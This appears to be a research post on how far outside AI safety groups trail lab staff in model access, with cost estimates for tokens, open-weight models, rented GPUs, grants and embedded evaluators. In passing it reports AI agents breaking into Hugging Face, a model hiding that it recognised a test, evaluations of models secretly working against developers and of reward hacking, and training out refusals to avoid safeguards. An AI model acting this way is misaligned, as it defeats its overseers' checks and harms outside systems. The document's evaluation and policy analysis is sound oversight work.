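The nonprofit can buy B/P tokens, its budget divided by the list price, but a model that isn't for sale has no list price. Raising the budget from $100,000 to $100 million wouldn't get the nonprofit any tokens from that model. The price of an ability starts to fall only when some developer sells it, so a group that waits for a lower price adds that wait to the delay before release. If lab staff have a model three months before launch and the nonprofit buys it three months after launch, the nonprofit is six months behind.

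### Dates and index points

The simplest measure of lag is the number of days between when staff start using a model and when anyone can buy access to it. Another is the difference, in points on a capability index, between the best model staff can use on a given day and the best one on sale. Both need dates that labs rarely publish.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives some of the dates for Anthropic. METR's team, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August 12. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). One of METR's charts compares Anthropic's public and internal models, and dates each internal model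 from when most employees could use it. The people who trained a model probably had it sooner, so the chart may understate their lead. It seems about right for an ordinary five-person lab team.

Brinton calculated the average lead of about five points mentioned earlier from this chart, by comparing the two sides day by day from late February, when most staff could use an early version of Mythos Preview, to late September.

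Anthropic first sold the public a Mythos-class model, Fable 5, on June 9, about three and a half months after most of its staff got access to the early Mythos Preview. An average lead of five points is consistent with a wait that long, because the lead disappears at each release and returns when staff get a better model. For example, if staff got a model eight points better than anything on sale, the public got it 100 days later, and staff got the next model 60 days after that, the average lead over the 160 days would be 8 × 100/160, or five points.

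On Epoch AI's own index, the best score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. At that rate, five points take a little over four months. But METR's chart uses Anthropic's version of the index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, explains that Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and that only sparse data link it to Epoch AI's, so scores on the two are not directly comparable.

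Dividing the five points by the rate on Anthropic's own scale is safer. Anthropic has estimated that its scores rose 15.5 points a year before Opus 4.5 and 28.8 points a year afterwards. Five points are about four months of progress at the earlier rate and two months at the later one. The average lead was therefore probably between two and four months, and the lower figure looks more likely for this period.

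### How fast the labs are moving

METR used the same index to measure how quickly Anthropic's models are improving. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses give speedups from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, though it wouldn't be surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation.

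The faster rate matters for outside groups even if the lag stays the same length, because a three-month lag equaled about four points at Anthropic's old rate and equals about seven at the new one.

The evidence has some large gaps. METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could speed up other developers, which is plausible, but readers have to take much of the conclusion on trust. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's unreleased models. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

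Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between capabilities and safety. That split would have been the most useful number for comparing the two teams. Faster research at Anthropic gives its safety researchers an advantage only if they get a share of the models and computing behind it, and METR could not say how large that share is.

Even evaluators with unusual access inform the public late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) looked at the models Anthropic had on July 15. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. It published the review on November 5, sixteen weeks after July 15.

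### Nardo's projection

Nardo argues that a lag of fixed length will cost outsiders more and more. Let U(T) be the uplift from the best internal model at time T, meaning how many times faster research goes with the model than without it. Outsiders with a lag of δ get U(T − δ), so the lab's advantage is

*advantage = U(T) / U(T − δ)*

If uplift grew exponentially, this ratio would never change. For example, if uplift doubled every year, a three-month lag would always make the same 19% difference. The ratio grows only if uplift grows superexponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the last. Nardo expects superexponential growth and illustrates it with numbers from the AI Futures model, a forecast of how AI might speed up its own development.

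The first four columns below come from Nardo's figures for software research. The last column is an added test that assumes a fifth of the work, such as choosing questions and checking results, still goes at human pace. The overall speed-up is then 1 / (0.2 + 0.8/U).

| Date in the forecast | Uplift for lab staff | Uplift for outsiders three months behind | Lab's advantage | Advantage if a fifth of the work stays at human pace |
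|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| February 2029 | 84 | 9 | 9 | 1.4 |
| May 2029 | 1,700 | 84 | 20 | 1.05 |

With a six-month lag, the lab's advantage on Nardo's figures would be 1.9, then 25, then 189.

These projections come from one forecasting model, and Nardo put question marks beside the outsiders' figures for June 2028. Nardo also expects the table to overstate the gap, because outsiders do less software research and more of the work that AI speeds up less.

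The last column shows how much depends on that. If people still do a fifth of the work at their usual speed, nobody can work more than five times as fast as before. Lab staff with an uplift of 84 work 4.8 times as fast, and outsiders with an uplift of 9 work 3.5 times as fast. By May 2029 both are close to the fivefold limit and the gap has nearly closed. If people did only a fiftieth of the work, lab staff would be about four times as fast as outsiders in February 2029.

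It is hard to say which share is realistic. The rejected papers in the Kirgis study suggest that judgement is still a large part of open-ended research. But the forecast for February 2029 assumes an AI better than the top human experts. By then, a safety team wouldn't need to keep people on a fifth of the work, but it might well do so if it didn't trust the models to check themselves.

Nardo suggests that giving outsiders the same models as insiders might be worth more than having ten times as many outside researchers. For the five-person nonprofit, equal access would be worth about two extra researchers in the first row and more than forty in the second, or only two in the second if a fifth of the work stays at human pace. A funder can rely on the tenfold figure only if they accept both the late dates in the forecast and that AI will do nearly all the work.

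METR's measurements give a partial check on where things stand relative to Nardo's forecast. If the rate of progress at Anthropic has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. In Nardo's forecast, uplift is about 1.5 in December 2027 and 2 in March 2028, so Anthropic may be more than a year ahead of it. The comparison is loose because METR measured all progress in benchmark scores, including progress from bigger training runs, while the forecast covers only software research.

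METR's data don't yet show superexponential growth, though. They fit a straight line that became steeper in late 2025, and it would take more such increases in slope to support Nardo's curve. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

### What lengthened the lag in 2026

Three episodes this year show different ways the lag can grow. In the first, the restricted release of Mythos Preview in April left safety groups that weren't partners waiting until June for Fable 5.

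On June 12, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw both, and outside researchers had to wait again until Anthropic restored them on July 1. Including this period raises Brinton's average lead from about 5 points to 5.4. Over roughly 210 days, that increase implies that the lead averaged four or five points wider during the 19-day withdrawal, though rounding makes this estimate rough. A nonprofit that had moved its work to Fable 5 before the withdrawal would have had to move it back.

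Writing in late June, during the withdrawal, Nardo expected governments to make releases steadily harder. In the discussion below the post, Nardo gave perhaps a 10% chance that the Mythos generation would be the last that almost anyone could buy. That hasn't happened so far, as Anthropic has since sold Fable 5.1 and 5.2 and OpenAI has sold GPT-6 Astra.

The third episode is ongoing. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. People inside the companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

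One proposal is to keep the model in-house and let outsiders benefit through products for business, science and maths. Such products might suit a drug company, but they would be much less useful to an outside safety group, which needs to give the model its own instructions and run its own tests.

OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

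Reports conflict about what Anthropic has done. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) describes a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining the next model, with no change to the models now on sale. A pause in releases lengthens the lag between internal use and public release if staff keep using the new models, while a delay in pretraining also delays staff access to the next model and gives the public time to catch up. The second account is probably right, since it follows the wording of the essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced the decision.

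### Whether one seller is enough

Competition could keep the lag short even if some labs stop selling their best models. Labs need revenue, and a reader who replied to Nardo couldn't see how they would keep it growing without releasing better models. If one lab withholds its best model, a rival can win its customers by selling its own, so outside groups may need only one willing lab.

This puts a limit on how far behind outsiders can fall:

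*outsiders' lag behind the leader ≤ seller's distance behind the leader + seller's own release lag*

If the leading lab releases nothing, and a rival two months behind sells its models after one month, outsiders are at most three months behind the leader. This limit is useful only while the rival stays close. If the leader's unreleased models double its research speed, a rival without such models could soon be much more than two months behind.

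The limit also applies only to using models to do research. A group that wants to know whether the leader's unreleased model deceives its users can't find out by testing a rival's model.

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Patel (2026) gives three reasons why even a lab that wants money might stop selling its models. Releasing a model takes a lot of work on classifiers, interfaces, cloud partners, legal questions and extra training for everyday tasks, which competes with research on the next model. Labs might also fear a public or government backlash if each release threatened more jobs. And a lab that expects to reach superintelligence first may think doing so will earn far more than today's sales, and so use its chips for its own research.

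At present that would be expensive. The SemiAnalysis panel estimates that inference brings in more than $60 million a year per megawatt, so a lab that moved ten megawatts from customers to research would give up more than $600 million a year. Nardo thinks a lab could perhaps manage this by growing on the models it already sells, showing investors private demonstrations, taking government money or finding other products to sell. These are all possible, but none is as easy as selling tokens to customers who already want more. For the next year or so, the commercial case for selling seems stronger to me than the case for holding back, unless safety worries or governments decide the matter.

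Government action is the weak point in the one-seller argument because it can stop several labs from selling at once, and competition helps only if at least one lab is allowed to sell.

Most safety researchers at labs might also be outsiders by then. Another reader pointed out that the leading lab at the critical moment will employ only some of them, and may limit its best model to a small group of staff. Those left out would have the same problem as the nonprofit, but would still have their employer's other models and machines.

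### Rules that would delay internal use

A rule could slow down internal use instead of speeding up release. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first and longer later, before a lab may use a newly trained model to help develop a more capable one. Gangwar's *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (2026) reports that Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day version. Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026) describes it as experimental and says it applies to research that expands AI capabilities.

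If such a wait also covered safety research, and release dates didn't move, it would shorten the lag by its own length. About 105 days, or three and a half months, passed between staff use of the early Mythos Preview and the launch of Fable 5. A 14-day wait would have cut that lag to about 91 days, a 60-day wait to 45, and a 90-day wait to 15.

But these waits seem designed to slow work on more capable models, so a lab's safety team could presumably use a new model from the first day, leaving the nonprofit as far behind that team as before. Rojas reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to projects that include alignment. That may be good for safety, but it adds the equivalent of 20 teams of five on the lab's side.

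Brinton wants a simpler rule, under which labs could use only publicly released models for their own research and development. Brinton argues that a hidden lead makes labs less transparent and intensifies the race between them, and that the rule would cost labs little revenue and still let the US stay ahead of China. If the rule covered safety research, the lab team and the nonprofit would get each model on the same day.

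Patel would go further and require a lab to sell a model publicly for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. Labs could still take as long as they liked to prepare the release. Patel would accept a public version that refused frontier machine-learning research, so that foreign rivals couldn't use it to catch up during the wait. That exception could remove much of the benefit for safety groups, since such refusals also block some safety work.

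The main argument for both proposals is that a model too dangerous to sell is too dangerous to use for building the next one. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, makes the related point that safeguards have to cover risky uses inside companies as well as public releases. The main argument is strong if the model itself might misbehave, because an untrustworthy model with access to a lab's training systems could corrupt its successors. It is weaker if the worry is misuse, because a lab might reasonably fear that one customer in a million would get help with a bioweapon without having the same fear about its own staff. Patel replies that monitors too weak to catch a customer making a weapon are also too weak to catch agents misbehaving in the data centre. That is probably true of some monitors, but filtering biology questions and checking for tampered training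 data require different tools, and a lab could be good at only one of them.

Any of these rules would require the dates that METR had to go inside Anthropic to collect. A regulator could ask labs to publish the first day most employees could use each model and the first day anyone could buy it. These dates would let outsiders track the lag without eleven weeks of interviews, and they wouldn't reveal how the lab built the model.

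## Test whether an open-weight model can do the work

A safety group can use an open-weight model without anyone's permission, and the developer can't filter what the group asks its own copy. The model has to be nearly as capable as closed models to do research work, and if the group is studying the model itself, it has to be similar enough to the models labs deploy for the findings to apply to them.

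### How far behind the best open models are

At the start of December 2026, the strongest open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared models on an index of general ability from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. For each open model, he counted the days since a publicly sold closed model first scored as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days behind by December 3. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

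The leading open-weight model changes often. In September it was Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro (Franzen, 2026, *'Better than DeepSeek'*). An average over many releases is therefore a steadier measure of how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch AI puts the average gap at four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gets 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can finish, and estimates that closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open ones can.

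Other tests show a longer lag. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. In cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the best open model six to seven months behind, while the UK AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months (Semafor, *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds*, 2026). The post *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones.

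Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so public benchmarks may overstate how capable open models are. A safety team's own tasks are more like private benchmark questions, since no developer has seen them. The longer figure is therefore probably the better guide to how well an open model will do research.

These figures all compare open models with closed models already on sale. Lab staff have recently been two to four months ahead of the public, so a nonprofit that relies on open models is five to seven months behind lab staff by Raschka's count, or 10 to 14 months behind if the private benchmarks are right.

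### What an open worker costs

The best open models are not especially cheap. Kimi K3, the July model that K3.1 Pro improved on, costs $3 per million tokens read, or 30 cents if they are cached, and $15 per million written, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*. These match the Claude Sonnet prices used in earlier examples. K3.1 Pro costs $2 and $10, and Solvimon's *Kimi K3 pricing vs the frontier* (2026) gives the same prices for GPT-6.2 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

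The big savings come from slightly less capable models. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists V4 Pro at 66 cents per million input tokens, 2.2 cents per million cached input tokens and $1.98 per million output tokens. Prices double for seven hours each weekday, but those hours fall in the evening and night in the United States, so a team there can work all day at the lower rate.

The table shows what the example agent from the rate-limit calculation would cost at these prices, with the same caching. The DeepSeek figures assume that the agent runs around the clock and is charged the peak price when it applies.

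| Model | Cost of one agent-hour | Agent-hours for $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, or Claude Sonnet at $3 and $15 | $3.19 | 31,000 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, if cached text costs a tenth of the normal price | $2.12 | 47,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.44 | 226,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.14 | 690,000 |

With V4 Pro, the nonprofit could keep about 26 agents running all year, using about 1.4 trillion tokens, counting reread text. The lab team's $750,000 of tokens would be about the same number at Sonnet's prices with the same caching. So the nonprofit can match the lab team's token count if it accepts a weaker model. The volume ratio stays at 7.5 because it is based on the tokens' value at list prices.

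A cheaper model can cost more per finding if it fails more often. In the earlier example, an attempt costs $3,650 and works one time in ten. Switching from Sonnet to V4 Pro cuts the token cost from $1,000 to about $140 and the total to $2,790. If the success rate then drops below about 7.6%, each finding costs more than it did with Sonnet. An audit takes far less of a researcher's time, so a cheap model can fail much more often there and still be worth using.

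Models also differ in how much text they write to do the same job. On office-style tasks, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Kimi K3 wrote 120,000 tokens and took 83 turns per task, compared with 42,000 tokens and 54 turns for Moonshot's earlier K2.6. K3 also took about 2.5 times as long as Claude Fable 5, partly because Moonshot's own service was slow.

### Trying one as a researcher or an auditor

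There is some evidence that open models can do research. Moonshot reports that K3 scored 48.3 on MLS-Bench-Lite, which gives an agent five hours to invent a machine-learning method for each of 30 tasks. Moonshot ran the test in its own set-up, so the score is hard to compare with those of closed models. Like most such evidence, the score also comes from tasks that a program can grade.

A group can get better evidence by testing the model on the work the group does. To test an open model as an auditor, it could train a small model to misbehave in a known way, run the same Petri instructions with both the auditor it already trusts and the open one, and count how often each finds the misbehavior. A 30-turn audit that costs about $3 with Sonnet as both auditor and judge would cost about 60 cents with V4 Pro off-peak, even without caching. A hundred audits with each would cost about $360.

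To test the open model as a judge, researchers could score 40 of the transcripts by hand and see how often its scores match theirs. At $25 a transcript, this would cost $1,000, nearly three times as much as the audits.

Control researchers have an extra reason to try an open-weight model. Cyber safeguards blocked some of their work on closed models, and a model they run on their own machines isn't subject to anyone else's classifiers. It may still refuse because of its training, but they can train it further to change that.

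### Renting GPUs or buying tokens

A group can run an open model on rented GPUs or buy tokens from a company that hosts it. Renting pays only above a certain level of use:

*break-even tokens per day = (24 × number of GPUs × hourly rent) / hosted price per token*

The number of GPUs needed depends mostly on memory. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and stores most of them in half a byte each, so its weights take up at least 1.4 terabytes. Eight of Nvidia's B200 chips hold 1.44 terabytes, which leaves almost no room for the text the model is processing. One server of eight B300s has enough memory, at about 2.2 terabytes.

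Together AI's *Two leaders. One platform* lists B300s on demand at $11.49 an hour each, so the server costs about $2,200 a day. *Tokenomics, behind the scenes*, from the inference provider Umans, puts K3's hosted price at about 50 cents per million tokens for typical agent work. At those prices, renting the server breaks even with hosted inference at about 4.4 billion tokens a day, which is what 30 of the example agents use running non-stop. The nonprofit can afford three or four agents at the hosted price.

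Even with 30 agents, renting may not save money, because a server produces far fewer tokens in total when each user needs fast replies. Umans cites SemiAnalysis measurements in which each B300 produced up to 12,600 tokens a second when users got slow replies. At Together's rent, that costs 25 cents per million tokens. The cost rises to about $1.50 per million when each user gets 200 tokens a second.

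SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* reports that K3, running on a B300 at 50 tokens a second per user, costs 10.3 cents per million tokens for a large cloud company that owns its chips. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T* puts such a company's cost at $2.26 per chip-hour, about a fifth of what Together charges in rent. For a renter, the same tokens would cost about 52 cents per million, slightly more than the hosted price, so renting at that speed would never save money, however many agents the group ran.

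K3.1 Pro's list prices are a third lower than K3's, so if it runs at the same speed, the break-even rises to 6.6 billion tokens a day, or 45 agents. If a researcher spends two hours a day keeping the server going, at $150 an hour, the break-even rises by another 600 million tokens a day.

Umans sells hosted tokens, so it has an interest in making them look cheap, but the rent is in line with the market. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the market rent for a B300 at $10.85 on November 28.

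Renting a server makes most sense for a short burst of work. Suppose a group has a week's worth of work for 60 agents and doesn't mind slow replies. The server would cost about $15,400 and the hosted tokens about $30,500. If the agents kept the server only half busy, the two would cost about the same.

Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for K3. At Together's price, they would cost $735 an hour and use up the nonprofit's whole budget in less than six days. Larger clusters can produce tokens more cheaply, but only for customers with enough work to fill them.

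These rents also raise the cost of the small-model projects. The estimates so far assumed $3 an hour for a research GPU, but Together charges $5.99 on demand for an H200 and $3.99 for an H100. At those rates, the GPU time for the nonprofit's 60 small-model problems would cost about $29,000 instead of $14,000, and a week on the 72-billion-parameter model would cost $64,000 instead of $48,000. The nonprofit could still afford all 60 problems but would have little left for audits.

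### What researchers can do with the weights

A group that wants to study an open model usually needs its weights, because hosted tokens are of limited use for this. The weights give the group most of the access that the labs' own staff have. Researchers can retrain the model, read its activations (the numbers it computes while processing text), or change those activations partway through and see how the answer changes. They can write the start of a reply, which DeepSeek also allows through its API as a test feature. They can also train out the refusals to make something close to a helpful-only version, though anyone with bad intentions can do the same.

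They can also repeat a result exactly, provided they keep the same weights, software and numerical precision. That is hard with hosted models, because the company decides when to retire them. Moonshot AI's *Model Pricing* says the company stopped offering its K2 models to new users on October 31 and plans to retire them by the end of December. A researcher who published a result on hosted K2 in the summer has a few weeks left to check it there, though anyone who saved the weights can still check it after that.

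Published weights don't usually come with the training data or the checkpoints from training. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones, whose developers also publish the data and code. His examples of open source include Pythia, from the nonprofit EleutherAI, and OLMo, from the research institute Ai2. Mozilla found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. So a team that wants to know when an unwanted behavior appeared during training generally has to use a less capable model such as OLMo.

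### Shared machines for large open models

Few groups can afford to keep a server running for experiments that take seconds. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a public service in the United States, lets many researchers share models that are already loaded. Northeastern University developed it with the national supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*.

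A researcher writes ordinary code on a laptop, for example to record the activations at layer 20, or to replace them and let the model continue. The NNsight software package turns the code into a description of these operations, which *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) calls an intervention graph. NDIF runs the graph inside the shared model and sends back the results. A request may take only a fraction of a second, after which the model is free for someone else.

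NDIF is free for research and teaching, but users need a US affiliation or a US collaborator. Groups anywhere can run NNsight on their own hardware. The models on NDIF's list include several sizes of Llama 3.1 (July 2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025). They are good enough for studying how a large model represents a concept, but much less useful for studying how a 2026 agent behaves over a day of work.

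Argonne National Laboratory runs another public service, which gives scientists access to language models on its supercomputers, so it is more useful for doing research than for looking inside a model (Gaulin, *Argonne National Laboratory Launches Large-Scale AI Inference Service for Open Science*).

*NDIF resilient ecosystem* argues for letting researchers examine and modify a model without holding its weights. A lab could run a similar service for its closed models and let vetted outsiders take measurements inside them, though it would still have to decide which activations might reveal trade secrets.

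### When a result carries over

The two Anthropic studies got different results when they moved from small open models to Claude. The April weak-teacher method scored 0.78 on small models but gained only half a point on Claude Sonnet 4. In August, an automated search on the early Opus 4.8 checkpoint got about nine tenths as far as Anthropic's own training.

The results probably differ because the researchers took a finished method to a new model in April, while in August the agents searched again on the new model and could drop whatever didn't work there. A safety team should therefore expect a way of finding fixes to transfer better than any single fix. But the evidence is only one success and one failure, from the same company, on different problems.

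An outside group can check part of this itself. In the week-long run on the 72-billion-parameter model, the agents used about 70 GPU-hours for each version they submitted, which costs about $280 at Together's price. The group could try each of the ten winning fixes from the small models on the larger one for under $3,000, plus the cost of audits. If a fix that worked on a 2-billion-parameter model is much less effective on the 72-billion-parameter one, there is little reason to expect it to work on Claude.

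Findings about behaviour are easier to check on closed models. If an open model deceives its user in a certain situation, the group can cheaply test closed models in the same situation through the API. Findings from training or activations usually can't be checked this way, so they stay unconfirmed for closed models unless a lab repeats the experiment.

### Relying on other companies' weights

Most of the leading open models come from China, where companies publish their models partly in response to American limits on advanced chips, according to DW. Any of these companies could keep its next model closed. American politicians could also restrict the use of Chinese models, although Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban this year and decided against it.

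If Chinese releases stopped, groups would keep the models they had already downloaded, and K3's weights fit on an ordinary hard drive. But those models would fall further behind every month. The best remaining source would be American developers, whose models include Ergo, which is 84 days behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Behaviour that only the strongest models show is a harder problem. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 performed significantly below the latest frontier models at hacking. A group that wants to know how an expert hacking agent might escape its test environment would learn little from K3, because it might fail for lack of skill.

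If a behaviour comes with ability, outside groups can study it once an open model catches up, but if it comes from how one lab trained one model, it may never appear in an open model. Mythos Preview, for example, sometimes showed internal signs of recognising that it was being tested without saying so. Researchers could look for the same pattern in Kimi K3.1 Pro, but if they didn't find it, they still wouldn't know how far to trust the next Mythos.

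## Count free credits, grants and places inside the labs

Labs give some outside groups free tokens, governments and foundations pay for computing, and in 2026 a few evaluators moved into the labs' offices, where they can study unreleased models directly. Most of this help is small, short-term or tied to one task. A funder who hears that a group has "lab credits" or "people inside OpenAI" can easily mistake that for the access a lab employee has.

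### Credits and grants

OpenAI's programme for outside researchers has offered up to $1,000 of API credits, and Anthropic and Google have run similar programmes. At $4 an hour, $1,000 keeps one agent running for about ten days. Five lab researchers who each spend $600 a day use the same amount in less than three hours.

Grants can be far larger. When the UK AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project in July 2025, it offered up to £1 million (about $1.3 million) per project. If the nonprofit won the maximum and spent it all on tokens over two years, it would just match the lab team, with nothing left for salaries. If it spent a fifth of the grant on tokens, it would have an extra $130,000 a year for them. All these programmes may have changed their terms since.

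The table adds different amounts of help to the nonprofit's $100,000 and compares the total with the lab team's $750,000 a year.

| Help | Value per year | Share of the nonprofit's budget | Share of the lab team's use | Volume ratio with the help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 0% | 0% | 7.5 |
| One $1,000 credit | $1,000 | 1% | 0.1% | 7.4 |
| A $1,000 credit for each researcher | $5,000 | 5% | 0.7% | 7.1 |
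| A fifth of a two-year, £1 million grant | $130,000 | 130% | 17% | 3.3 |
| Tokens without a markup, if m is 0.3 | $233,000 | 233% | 31% | 2.25 |
| Enough to match the lab team | $650,000 | 650% | 87% | 1 |

A $1,000 credit is useful for a pilot study, but it hardly changes the ratio of the lab's spending to the nonprofit's. The larger grant more than halves that ratio. However, if the lab's spending on its team triples in a year, the lab will be spending almost ten times as much as the nonprofit with the grant.

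These amounts are small for a lab. At an m of 0.3, producing the $650,000 of tokens the nonprofit needs to draw level would cost the lab $195,000, probably less than it pays one experienced researcher.

Foundation grants are easy to count twice. The nonprofit's $100,000 for inference might already be a foundation grant, so only money beyond it narrows the gap.

Public research computing mostly reduces the GPU bill. The shared services described earlier, NDIF and Argonne's, save a group from running its own server, but a large allocation of GPU time would be worth much more. Three week-long runs on the 72-billion-parameter model need 48,000 GPU-hours, or about $190,000 at Together's price. If a national supercomputing centre provided those hours, the nonprofit could pay for the $79,000 of tokens from its own budget and do work it otherwise couldn't afford.

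Like cheaper tokens, credits and grants only help with models that are on sale.

### Free tokens for evaluators

Evaluators who work with the labs get more support. OpenAI says in its 2025 account of external testing that it offers all its outside assessors compensation, either as direct payment or as subsidised model use, such as API credits. Some decline it, and OpenAI says no payment depends on the results.

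METR is one of the groups that take no payment. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* names OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI among the companies that have given it access and tokens, which it uses for "evaluations, research, and engineering". So the free tokens support some of METR's everyday work as well as its testing of the labs' models. METR doesn't say how many tokens it gets, or whether its engineers can use unreleased models.

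An engineer who used tokens at the rate OpenAI's median researcher did in August would need $150,000 of them a year, more than the nonprofit's whole inference budget. An evaluator that received that much in free credits would depend heavily on the companies it evaluates, even if it accepted no money from them.

### METR inside Anthropic

Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work inside a lab with access to its internal systems. The case for them became much stronger after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught that incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may come from models that a lab uses internally long before release. Many also depend on the lab's monitoring and procedures,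 which nobody can examine through an API.

METR had already tried part of this for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each participating lab gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a lab has released a new model.

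On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company equipment, a workspace in its offices and the use of its internal tools. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes this as employee-level access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the six can use the tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, and that Anthropic has no veto over METR's risk analysis. Anthropic can still require METR to redact some sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). In the same article, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

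For example, Anthropic gave METR's staff free tokens for an eleven-week assessment of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny reports that the staff used the tokens mostly for data analysis. Anthropic also shared the private version of its risk report with METR. Anthropic made heavy redactions, but METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and disclose the redactions. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

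This is probably the best access any outside group had in 2026. But the six can use Anthropic's tools only to find out how risky Anthropic's work is, not to run their own research programme on its models.

### Four pilots at OpenAI

On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", following a similar pledge from Anthropic. Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to work on and seven principles for them. One principle gives OpenAI time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

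OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16, with four organisations: Apollo and METR, both already well-known evaluators; Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave; and Goodfire, an interpretability company. The table lists the terms, taken from the organisations' own announcements and from OpenAI's text as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

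| Assessor | Question | What OpenAI provides | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Could models secretly work against their developers, and would safeguards notice? | Selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, tools and computing | Free discussion only with pre-approved staff |
| METR | What misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run did its tests and monitors miss? | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Only that run in the first phase |
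| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking? | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents and computing | Nothing published about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internals show about how training is going? | Material for analysing model internals on Goodfire's own platform | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

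These terms include access that money can't buy, such as checkpoints, raw reasoning and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run, and OpenAI has agreed in principle to a further test of its monitoring.

Transluce says its access in its pilot with OpenAI is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December. Transluce can ask for more access during that time, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. The two organisations plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details.

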